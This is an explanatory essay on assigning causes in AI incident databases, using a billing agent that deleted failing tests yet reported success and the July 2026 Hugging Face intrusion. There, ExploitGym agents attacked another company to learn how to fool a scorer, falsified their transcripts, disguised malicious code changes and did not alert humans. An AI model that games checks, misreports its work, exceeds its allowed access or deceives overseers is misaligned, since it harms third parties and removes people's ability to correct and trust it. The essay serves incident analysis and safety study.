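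The WHO-UMC scale gives earlier knowledge and statistical chance a smaller role because drug monitors are looking for unexpected reactions, which is sensible for finding cases to follow up. But readers can't check a percentage in an AI incident record without knowing the prior behind it, so each record should state that prior and the alternatives that produced the range.

Confidence in one record should also stay separate from confidence in a pattern across records. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that a safety signal typically needs more than one case. For a series of cases, the centre replaces its single-case scale with the Bradford Hill criteria, which include the strength and consistency of an association. Ten similar AI records, each with a 24% probability of an unassigned goal, don't automatically make a strong case against the model, because all ten probabilities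 may depend on the same mistaken prior.

### The billing event on three dates

The table shows how the assessment of the billing event changes as new evidence arrives. The figures are invented. This database names a single explanation only if its probability is above 80%.

| | March 3 | March 10 | April 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The developer's complaint | The session log, without the contents of the context window | The contents of the context window, and 40 reruns |
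| Evidence quality | Description only | Partial log | Full log and reruns |
| Assessment status | Cannot be assessed from this source | Unknown | Answered |
| Probability of an unassigned goal | Blank | 24% | 91% |
| Range | Blank | 6–60% | 66–98% |
| Cause | Blank | Undetermined | Unassigned goal |
| Missing evidence | Session log, requested | Context window, requested | None requested |

On March 3, the coder knows only that eleven files are missing and that the agent reported success. The coder leaves the probability blank because readers could mistake the 5% prior for a finding about this agent.

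On March 10, the log shows that the agent deleted exactly the tests that failed, which raises the probability of an unassigned goal to 24%, as before. Priors of 1% and 20% produce the ends of the range. A misreading, lost context, and missing knowledge or skill have a combined probability of 64%, so the coder can record that a capability failure is likely without deciding which of these explains it.

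By April 2, the provider has supplied the contents of the context window. They show that the instruction was in view when the agent deleted the files, which rules out lost context. The investigator then makes eleven different tests fail, and the agent deletes them in 13 of 20 runs. In another 20 runs, the investigator tells the agent that a missing test counts as a failure, and the agent deletes none.

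Suppose the rerun results, taken together, are 20 times as likely under an unassigned goal as under the explanations that remain. On March 10, the odds of an unassigned goal were 30 to 95. Removing lost context as an explanation reduces the 95 to 60, and the reruns multiply the 30 by 20. The odds are now 600 to 60, a probability of about 91%. The coder doesn't use a higher ratio because the agent may have learned from the new scoring rule that the developer wanted the tests kept, and this could also have stopped an agent that had misread the instruction.

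The record should keep all three entries, with their dates and a sentence explaining each change. Without the earlier entries, a reader who saw "undetermined" in March couldn't tell whether the coder received new evidence by April or changed their mind. ICD 203 likewise requires analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning changed a judgment.

If the provider had deleted the only copy of the session log before the coder asked for it, the status would have stayed at "cannot be assessed from this source". The entry for missing evidence would have changed from "requested" to "lost", and the editor could have stopped waiting for an answer.

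## Linking a record to the developer's investigation

Usually only the company that built or ran an agent can supply a missing session log. It may also hold the model's reasoning text, standing instructions, training records and a copy of the model. A database editor can rarely obtain any of these. If the company has investigated the event or let someone else do so, the editor can at least record what the investigators concluded and what evidence they had.

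### What an investigator can see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors include the task, the tools, and the information the agent encountered. These factors lead to cognitive errors, which are observable faults in the agent's behavior.

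The framework also lists the information an investigator needs to test each possible cause. The table applies that list to the billing event.

| Information | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| System prompt and standing instructions | Did the company tell the agent to remove failing tests? |
| Everything the model received, in order | Was the developer's instruction still in the context window? |
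| Reasoning text | How did the model interpret "tests"? |
| Scaffolding logs | Did the software cut a path short or drop an error message? |
| Records of what the tools did | Did anything refuse the deletion before it succeeded? |
| Training records and change logs | Had training rewarded agents that deleted tests to get clean reports? |
| The same model version and settings | Does the agent delete different files when different tests fail? |

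The three groups would not work as values in a cause field, because "cognitive error" would cover both capability failures and goal-directed behavior. A system can make a cognitive error by doing its task badly, or by competently pursuing a different task, such as pressuring a user into a purchase instead of finding what suits them. The framework is more useful for deciding what to ask the company for.

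Even with all this information, a developer may not find the cause. After an April 2025 update caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. An editor shouldn't assume the cause is known just because the developer investigated.

Under the framework, companies would put the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log in the incident report, and keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. But companies may delete the complete logs before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. If the billing developer's complaint took six weeks to reach an editor, the log might already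 be gone. The record should include the date someone asked the company to preserve the evidence, and the company's answer.

### Early accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusually good test of these ideas because both the developer, OpenAI, and outside researchers investigated it. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers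 to the public.

In its first explanation, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. It described these findings as preliminary.

A week later, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark describes how cautiously the agent behaved on Hugging Face's systems, not why it was there.

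A coder who had only these accounts could reasonably have favored "forbidden means to the assigned goal", because the agents had problems to solve and apparently stole solutions to do so. But the accounts didn't include the agents' instructions, so the coder couldn't have checked what the assigned goal was.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR both published reports on August 26. A researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked on METR's report. In its technical report, OpenAI maintained its original explanation that the agents' motive was to cheat by finding solutions online. It attributed the wider incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

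METR concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly intended to help the agents disguise how they had obtained their flags, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. They hoped Hugging Face might hold clues to how the scorer worked.

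The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make the check they expected, so the agents could have submitted their flags immediately and received full marks.

METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
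| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as primarily motivated by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records for reasons other than finding a solution.

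Whether an agent already had the flag is better evidence of its goal than the classifications are, because an agent that only wanted the answer had no reason to continue once it had one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases their reasoning about the scorer kept them working on the attack days after they had found it. The summary still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but its explanation of why agents continued is closer to METR's account than to the technical report.

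An agent's motive affects the cause field. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail, so the assigned outcome was a working break-in through that weakness. An agent that attacked Hugging Face to learn how to do this was pursuing the assigned outcome by forbidden means, while one that wanted to fool the scorer was pursuing an unassigned goal, a passing score. Many of the agents were confident that their task was impossible and so would not have expected to find a working solution anywhere, which suggests they were pursuing the unassigned goal.

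The agents are unlikely to have mistaken the attack for part of their task. METR had classifiers examine between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that decided the attack was intended. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognized the attack as malicious and refused to join. These findings are evidence against Fortune's suggestion that the models may not have thought they were cheating. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

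Two other explanations from the fixed list have some support. An agent that joined because another agent assigned it the work meets the definition of outside manipulation, because it was following instructions from a source with no authority over it. The mistaken belief about the scorer counts as missing knowledge. It helps explain why the agents' cheating grew into an attack on another company, though not why they wanted to cheat.

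The record could therefore list pursuit of an unassigned goal as the main cause, with missing knowledge and instructions from other agents as contributing factors. METR's 60% is a share of agents, not a measure of the coder's uncertainty, so it should not go in the probability field. The 700 agents are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because most were copies of one model reading the same message board.

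### What the investigators could check

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their evidence changed greatly from the first visit to the last. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon received 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it.

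For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. These and the earlier set totaled about 1,300 transcripts and covered just over 90% of the board's activity. METR discovered only then that some agents had falsified the output of commands in their own transcripts. An honest report written after the first visit could have missed this. An incident record should therefore state how much of the relevant activity the investigators saw and how they got their sample.

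The falsified output also shows that a complete log can contain false information. METR found falsified output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. When OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents already had enough access to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that they made any important changes.

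The investigators could not rerun the internal model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. METR therefore couldn't test whether the agents would still attack Hugging Face if told how the scorer really worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company kept the model in restricted storage. An editor should record the missing rerun as "restricted" rather than "lost", because OpenAI could still allow one.

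OpenAI created a new evaluation of how often models compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This is useful evidence about how to prevent a recurrence, but the comparison changes the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it doesn't show what the agents in July were trying to do.

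Only OpenAI investigated how the behavior arose in training. Its technical report says that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the hidden program, copied it and received a reward. This is good evidence that training reinforced a habit of cheating, but it comes entirely from the company that did the training.

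METR could not check it, because the agreement excluded the behavior's origins in training, and OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained the internal model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine questions like these, including whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

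The record should also name any language model that analyzed the evidence. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Sol's analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the analysis did not plainly describe this as deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's work but was not confident that it would have caught them.

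### The developer's interest in the label

A developer has a reason to call an incident a misconfiguration, because it can correct a setting quickly and customers have less reason to worry about the model. The label may also be partly true. OpenAI hadn't meant to give its agents impossible tasks, and it had connected them to a shared service that let supposedly isolated agents notice one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

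Those faults belong in the record as contributing factors, since they explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face but not why they tried. A coder who accepted "misconfiguration" as the whole cause would lose that distinction.

OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned in its technical report and calls the incident a "warning shot" in its summary. An admission against a company's interest deserves some weight, although a developer might also benefit from publicity about how capable its models are.

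The technical report is less convincing when it describes the incident as an outlier. The scale of the attack was new, but much of the behavior behind it had appeared earlier. OpenAI itself reported that probing of infrastructure had increased during training. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, so agents were bound to meet very hard or impossible ones. Several researchers also told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

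With independent access, METR corrected part of the public account by giving a better-supported explanation of the motive and finding the falsified transcripts. However, OpenAI decided which dates the researchers could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to July 13. METR says the agreed period began on June 26, but that nearly all the transcripts it read were from July 7 or later. A record should give both the agreed period and the period the evidence covered.

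OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also says that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment during drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

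A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents, by law if companies wouldn't volunteer it. Without such access, "independent" covers too many arrangements to be a useful value in a schema, and the terms themselves are more informative.

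Agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because OpenAI drew on METR's work when it wrote its report and METR depended on OpenAI for its data. An editor should not count a claim that appears in both as independently confirmed unless METR checked it against the transcripts.

### Fields for investigations and revisions

A record should have a separate entry for each investigation. The table shows how an editor could fill in the entries for the Hugging Face incident.

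| Field | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Company staff, with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher, assisted by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who paid | OpenAI investigated itself | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI |
| Period covered | Training from May onward, the attack and the response | June 26 to July 13, but mostly from July 7 |
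| Evidence seen | Training runs, evaluation runs and internal systems | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Evidence not available | Reruns restricted after the incident | Training runs and reruns of the internal model |
| Control over publication | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Date published | August 26, 2026 | August 26, 2026 |
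| Stated cause | Cheating by looking for solutions, persistence on impossible tasks, and messages from other agents | Mainly a wish to understand the scorer in order to fool it |
| Disputed point | No tampering affected the logs that its graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contain falsified output |

An entry that records a disagreement should state the specific claims, as in the last row, because readers would not know what to check from the word "disputed" alone. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs, so both could be right. An editor could ask OpenAI whether its monitors read the same transcripts that METR received.

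The reports also appear to give conflicting figures for how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that agents cannot break into 30–40% of the targets through the specified weakness. Yet OpenAI's models had at some point produced a correct answer for all but 22% of the tasks. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent obtained the flag, so some of those answers may have come from unintended methods. If so, the 22% understates how often agents faced a task they could not honestly complete.

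As with the billing event, the record should keep its earlier labels. A careful coder might have entered these as the evidence appeared:

| Date | New information | Cause field |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent | Blank; cannot be assessed from this source |
| July 21 | OpenAI said its models had been looking for test solutions | Undetermined; forbidden means most likely |
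| July 28 | OpenAI said the unnamed model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release | No change; the description of the system corrected |
| August 26 | The two reports described the agents' instructions, their flags and their beliefs about the scorer | Pursuit of an unassigned goal, with contributing factors |

OpenAI's July 21 page is a reasonable model for recording corrections. The company added dated updates at the top and left the original text below, including its description of the internal model as "pre-release". Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections preserve a record of what an organization knew and why its account changed, and that silent changes would have been the real failure.

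Each revision should also record who coded it and whether the reason was new evidence, a different reading of the same evidence or a change in the schema's definitions. Otherwise, if a database's maintainers broadened the definition of an unassigned goal and recoded old records, readers could mistake the higher count for a rise in such incidents.

### What the law makes available

Some reporting laws already produce this kind of revision history. The European Commission's templates, for example, include an initial and a final report. An editor who obtains one of these reports should record whether it is the initial or final one, because a company may write the initial report before it has read most of its logs. OpenAI gave its first account of the Hugging Face attack a day after it linked the intrusion to its models, while METR needed three visits to obtain most of the transcripts.

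A final report may not be well founded either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted in 2025 that the European Union had called for root cause analyses without describing how companies should conduct them or what information they should use. Two companies could therefore report causes with equal confidence after very different investigations. The fields for evidence, access and payment would show how the investigations differed. If the authorities don't publish a report, an editor can still enter "filed, not public" and know whom to ask.

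In California, the label a developer gives an incident can affect whether the developer has to report it, because one clause of SB 53 covers models that use deception to get around their developer's controls. A developer that has already labeled an incident a "misconfiguration" has less reason to look for deception.

The Hugging Face incident would be a difficult case under this clause. Agents falsified output in their transcripts, but METR found only small tests, and the reasoning it saw about tampering concerned the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue over whether a scorer is one of the developer's controls. Other agents disguised malicious changes to Hugging Face's code, but that deception was aimed at a different company. The incident might not be exempt even though it happened during an evaluation, because the exemption is for tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym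 tests whether agents can break into software. The clause also requires that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, which would have to be established separately.

Evidence of deception can also arrive late. METR learned of the falsified output more than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so a company that considered the clause only at the start could reach the wrong answer in good faith. A database can make these decisions easier to revisit by recording deception in a separate field from the cause. The coder would enter what the agent falsified, whom or what it was trying to mislead, and whether it succeeded.

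## Coder disagreement and speculative labels

METR's researchers read about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and still found some of the agents' motives hard to tell apart. Most incidents never get such an investigation. Coders usually work from a news story or a few screenshots, and two careful coders can read the same story and record different causes.

### Rare labels and fine distinctions

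Suppose two coders each label 5 of 100 incidents goal-directed, but only two incidents get that label from both. They disagree about six incidents and agree about the other 94. Because both coders rarely use the label, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of incidents by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each coder had labeled 50 incidents goal-directed, the same number of disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.88.

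The lower figure reflects real disagreement between coders rather than a quirk of the formula. When one coder applies the label, the other agrees only 40% of the time, which is a problem for anyone using the database to study goal-directed agents. A database should publish that percentage next to its kappa.

The kappa is also unstable, because a single incident can make a scheme look respectable or useless. It would be 0.58 if the coders had agreed on three goal-directed incidents, and 0.16 if they had agreed on one. If goal-directed labels stay this rare, each coder would have to read about 1,000 records to label 50 of them goal-directed. Maintainers could save work by filling the test with suspicious cases, but agreement on those records may not predict agreement on the usual mix.

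Finer codes divide the few goal-directed incidents into even smaller groups. Coders could easily disagree about how to label a case from August 2026. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, an Australian named Andrew asked his agent to get him into a morning gym class. The agent reportedly exploited a weakness in the booking software and booked the class months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. It also removed the person at the top of the waiting list and couldn't put them back. It told Andrew that the software didn't check who was canceling a reservation, that it had "tested" this on the other customer, and that the cancellation "actually went through".

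Three coders could read the same few sentences and enter different labels. One could enter "forbidden means", because the agent knew it was canceling someone else's place and was still trying to get Andrew into the class. Another could enter "missing knowledge or skill", because "tested" and "actually" suggest that the agent didn't expect the cancellation to work. A third could enter "undetermined", because the definition of forbidden means requires a rule the agent could see, and nobody had told the agent not to exploit the software.

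### What published agreement figures cover

CSET used paired annotators for its older scheme and designed its later harm taxonomy partly to reduce variation between annotators. The designers added questions that directed annotators to the essential details, but some variation remained, which Paeth and colleagues attribute partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They give no kappa, so the size of the remaining variation is unclear. Causes are probably harder to code than harms, since news reports usually describe the harm, but readers often have to infer the cause.

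Engineers at Microsoft agreed much more closely. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted 156 serious service failures into four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model). Two raters first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each. A second, independent labeling of 31 incidents, about six from each engineer, gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.00. The researchers reported raw agreement of about 90%, which would be 28 matches out of 31, but a kappa of 0.89 fits 29 matches (94%) better.

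These coders had logs, dashboards and postmortem reports in which colleagues had already explained the root cause. Their rulebook also tied each category to things an engineer can look up, such as a timeout, a memory leak or invalid model weights, so they didn't have to decide what a model was trying to achieve.

If an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that came first in the incident summary. This rule helps coders agree whether or not the first cause was the most important. It may be reasonable for summaries written by engineers, but if coders applied it to news reports, their labels would depend on which cause the headline writer put first.

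*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 on 20 incidents. An outside engineer, working only from definitions and incident descriptions, assigned each incident to one of six classes and matched Bajaj's label every time. Twenty matches out of 20 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%, by the same calculation as for 20 reruns without a deletion, and at that rate kappa would be about 0.82. Bajaj discloses citing a paper by the engineer, so the two may think about failures more alike than two strangers would.

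The sample covered only five of the six broad classes, because the dataset had no real incidents in the sixth. It also didn't test any of the 26 subclasses, which contain the distinctions a cause field needs. If the billing agent lost its instruction after three hours, coders could choose "context-window saturation", which belongs to the model drift class, or "context truncation", which belongs to the integration class, so they could disagree even about the broad class.

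The two annotators also agreed on some labels that leave out the mechanism. The outside engineer flagged four of the 20 incidents as ambiguous. In two of them, a model had hallucinated legal advice or citations, but both annotators chose the safety and compliance class because of the legal consequences. In a third, an error by a Waymo car, both based the label on the cause named in the description. Bajaj takes the matches on ambiguous cases as strong evidence that the classes are clear. But two people following the wording of the same short text would also be likely to agree.

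Aviation has used nested cause codes for much longer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into four broad levels, from unsafe acts up to organizational influences, with finer categories under each. Reliability studies have generally found better agreement on the broad levels than on the finest codes. Coders who agree that a pilot made an error may still disagree about whether it was one of skill, decision or perception. Coders of AI incidents face a similar problem when they choose between a misread instruction, lost context and missing skill.

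Engineers with internal records mostly have to match a known cause to a category, while readers of news reports also have to work out the cause. The high kappas from Microsoft therefore support asking coders with a full log whether the model received an instruction before it acted, but they are little help in predicting how well two people would agree on "unassigned goal" after reading an article. Assessors of drug reactions also had to judge causes from incomplete case reports, so their kappas, which were mostly well below 0.89, may be a better guide.

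### What errors do to a count

Two coders can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, of which 20 involve goal-directed behavior. A coder applies the goal-directed label to 80% of those 20 (the sensitivity) and leaves it off 95% of the others (the specificity).

| | Labeled goal-directed | Not labeled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really goal-directed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other causes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
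| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The coder is right about 947 of the 1,000 incidents, but only 16 of the 65 goal-directed labels are correct, about one in four, and the published count is more than three times the true number. There are so many false labels mainly because ordinary failures are so common, so a more skilled coder would help less than one might hope. For even half of the goal-directed labels to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 98.4%.

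Such errors can also create a false trend. If the database receives 2,000 incidents the following year and 20 are again goal-directed, the same coder will label 16 of those correctly and mislabel 99 others as goal-directed. The count will rise from 65 to 115, an increase of 77%, even though the number of goal-directed incidents has not changed.

A database that knows its own error rates can correct the total:

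true share = (labeled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which recovers the 20 incidents. But a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the maintainers believed that specificity was 94%, they would estimate about 7 incidents, and at 96% they would estimate about 33. To measure a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, they would need about 1,800 incidents known to have other causes. No public database has anything close to that many incidents with full logs. The correction also fixes only the total, and can't identify which 16 of the 65 labels are right.

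### The July 2026 count in the press

Soon after a label is published, people usually start repeating it without its definition. On August 28, 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published new figures from its Loss of Control Observatory. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and a total of 1,664. The article's text correctly gives the increase as 93.67%, but its headline swaps two digits and gives 93.76%.

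That slip is harmless, but it matters when reports change what the number counts. The observatory counted user posts that contained clear evidence *suggesting* scheming or related behavior, according to the paper by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. The News International described the July incidents as AI systems "slipping their users' control". PhoneArena (2026) called them rogue behavior and wrote that they involve models "pursuing their own goals". The observatory's scale can't establish that, because it doesn't distinguish a model that used forbidden means from one that pursued a goal it wasn't assigned.

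PhoneArena also attributed a call for emergency measures to "UK regulators", although the observatory is a government-funded project run by a think tank, as PhoneArena notes in the same article. Common Dreams, an American news site, similarly changed the description of the paper's original 698 incidents, calling them "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". It left out the word "related", which had allowed for incidents that involved only misalignment or only concealment.

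Some outlets kept more of the detail. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that most of the incidents had caused no significant harm. It gave a figure of 338 for July 9 to August 7. The 306 figure covers a different period, so the two don't conflict, but a reader who saw both without the dates might think one was wrong.

It is accurate but misleading to say that incidents "nearly doubled" from June to July. The observatory found 306 incidents in July, or about 9.9 a day. It found 319 from February 9 to March 12, the last period the paper covers, or about 10.0 a day. If the method stayed the same, July was about as busy as late winter, and the increase reflects a low count in June as much as a high one in July.

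The count has since appeared in official material. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page repeats that deception and misalignment are "becoming more severe" and asks readers to discuss social media reports as evidence of real-world failures. The page notes that the reporting is partial and treats this as a sign that the true scale is higher. But gaps in coverage don't show whether the incidents already counted were labeled correctly.

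The count also became an entry in another database, an OECD monitor that uses AI to turn news coverage into incident entries. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* files all 300 or so cases as one "AI Incident". Its machine-written explanation refers to "injury to persons via cyberattacks", but the harm types it lists are "public interest" and "psychological". Someone counting entries would find one incident, and someone searching them for injuries could find an injury that the observatory may never have recorded.

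Comparisons between databases are no more reliable. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July. The observatory found about twice as many in July alone. The difference is weak evidence of how much either database misses, because the AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms of every kind from published reports, while the observatory collects users' posts about a particular kind of behavior.

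News articles can label the same event differently. When Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her email, PC Gamer treated it as a silly mistake and quoted Yue calling it a "rookie mistake". Engadget later listed it among stories in which bots "went rogue". Two coders who each relied on a different article would start with strong hints about different causes.

Journalists tend to repeat a database's terms without the definitions, so its maintainers can choose terms that are clear on their own. "306 user reports that suggest misalignment or concealment" would probably be reported more accurately than "306 loss of control incidents" with a definition on another page. Maintainers could also state next to the headline figure how many of the reports include a full transcript and how many anyone has investigated.

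### The case against inferring goals from anecdotes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in the animals, and lacked a strong theory to test. They recommend that research on scheming avoid the same mistakes.

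An incident database is open to all of these criticisms. Most of its records are anecdotes. "Pursuit of an unassigned goal" sounds like a human motive even when the schema defines it as a pattern of actions. And if coders haven't agreed on what an agent with such a goal would do differently, they can count almost any alarming behavior as evidence of one.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues start from similar criticisms of laboratory experiments. Critics have objected that some experiments encourage the unethical behavior they report, and that showing a model *can* scheme when prompted doesn't show that it tends to. The observatory is partly a response to these objections. Its incidents come from ordinary use, where nobody set out to elicit the behavior, so they may reveal more about what models tend to do.

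That answers the complaint about artificial tests well, but the complaint about anecdotes less well. A post on X is still a single story, and its author usually chose it because it was alarming. The thousands of sessions in which the same agent behaved well don't appear in the data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their approach to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients can report suspected drug reactions themselves. They argue that such reports are valuable even though nobody can fully verify each one. The comparison supports collecting reports, but not treating each one as a finding about what caused the incident.

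The best reply to Summerfield and colleagues is to make the anecdote testable. Rerunning the billing event with different failing tests does this, because it checks a prediction that could be false and requires no view about the agent's inner life. Transcripts can also test an explanation, as when they showed that agents continued the Hugging Face attack after finding their flags. The critique therefore applies most strongly to labels backed by neither a log nor a rerun, which would be most of the labels in a public database.

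Paeth and colleagues add a more general defense of recording uncertain events. It may be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system's behavior, even when reporting is compulsory. They note that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. This is a persuasive reason to keep a record of each event, but it doesn't mean a database has to name a cause for each one.

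### When every case defaults to malfunction

Leaving out the cause field would not stop people from assigning causes. The fields in the OECD's entry on the July count cover harm types, industries, affected groups and the system's task, but not the cause, so explanations end up in the free text. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) attributes the attack to the agent's "malfunction and unauthorized use".

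That entry dates from July 25, a month before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the monitor had little evidence. But "malfunction" is also a claim about the cause, and METR's evidence fits it poorly. The agents planned and carried out an intrusion over several days, and many did so to fool a scorer. A status field could have marked the entry "cannot be assessed from this source", and an editor would have known to return to it in August.

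Missing distinctions also make events hard to count. The monitor included the same breach in a second entry, the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), which also covers incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. The events in that entry may have had different causes.

Labeling every incident a malfunction can be more accurate overall than trying to identify the goal-directed ones, even though it misses all of them. In the example with 1,000 incidents, 20 were goal-directed. If the other 980 were all capability failures, a database that called every incident a malfunction would be right 98% of the time. The coder who tried to identify the goal-directed incidents was right only 94.7% of the time but found 16 of the 20.

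Whether those 16 are worth 49 false labels depends on how people use the labels. The 65 labeled incidents would be very useful leads for an investigator, who would find a real case about once in every four attempts, compared with once in 50 when choosing incidents at random. But a newspaper that reported 65 goal-directed incidents would be badly wrong, because only 16 were. This is a reason to record "needs investigation" separately from the cause.

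The default also favors some parties over others. A developer has much the same reason to prefer "malfunction" as "misconfiguration". But Engadget suggests that some stories of rogue agents feel like marketing, since an agent that goes too far at least appears powerful. These motives aren't evidence about a particular incident, but together they are a reason to require evidence before labeling one either a malfunction or goal-directed behavior.

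### Testing the remedies

Nesting the codes would let coders fall back on a broader category when they can't agree on a finer one. Misread instruction, lost context, and missing knowledge or skill would fall under "capability failure". Forbidden means and an unassigned goal would fall under "goal-directed behavior". Outside manipulation and behavior requested by the operator would form a third group.

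Take the two coders who each labeled 5 of 100 incidents goal-directed and shared two. Suppose each divides the other 95 about equally among the three kinds of capability failure. They agree on the exact kind in 60 cases, and on the exact kind of goal-directed behavior in one. The database could then publish:

- an exact cause for 61 incidents
- a broad cause for 33 incidents, 32 of them capability failures
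- "undetermined" for the six incidents on which the coders chose different groups

Collapsing the codes raises raw agreement from 61% to 94%, but kappa falls from about 0.44 to 0.37 because chance agreement rises even more. Nesting handles disputes about which capability failure occurred well, and these will probably be the most common kind. It doesn't help with the six incidents where the coders disagree about whether the agent was goal-directed at all.

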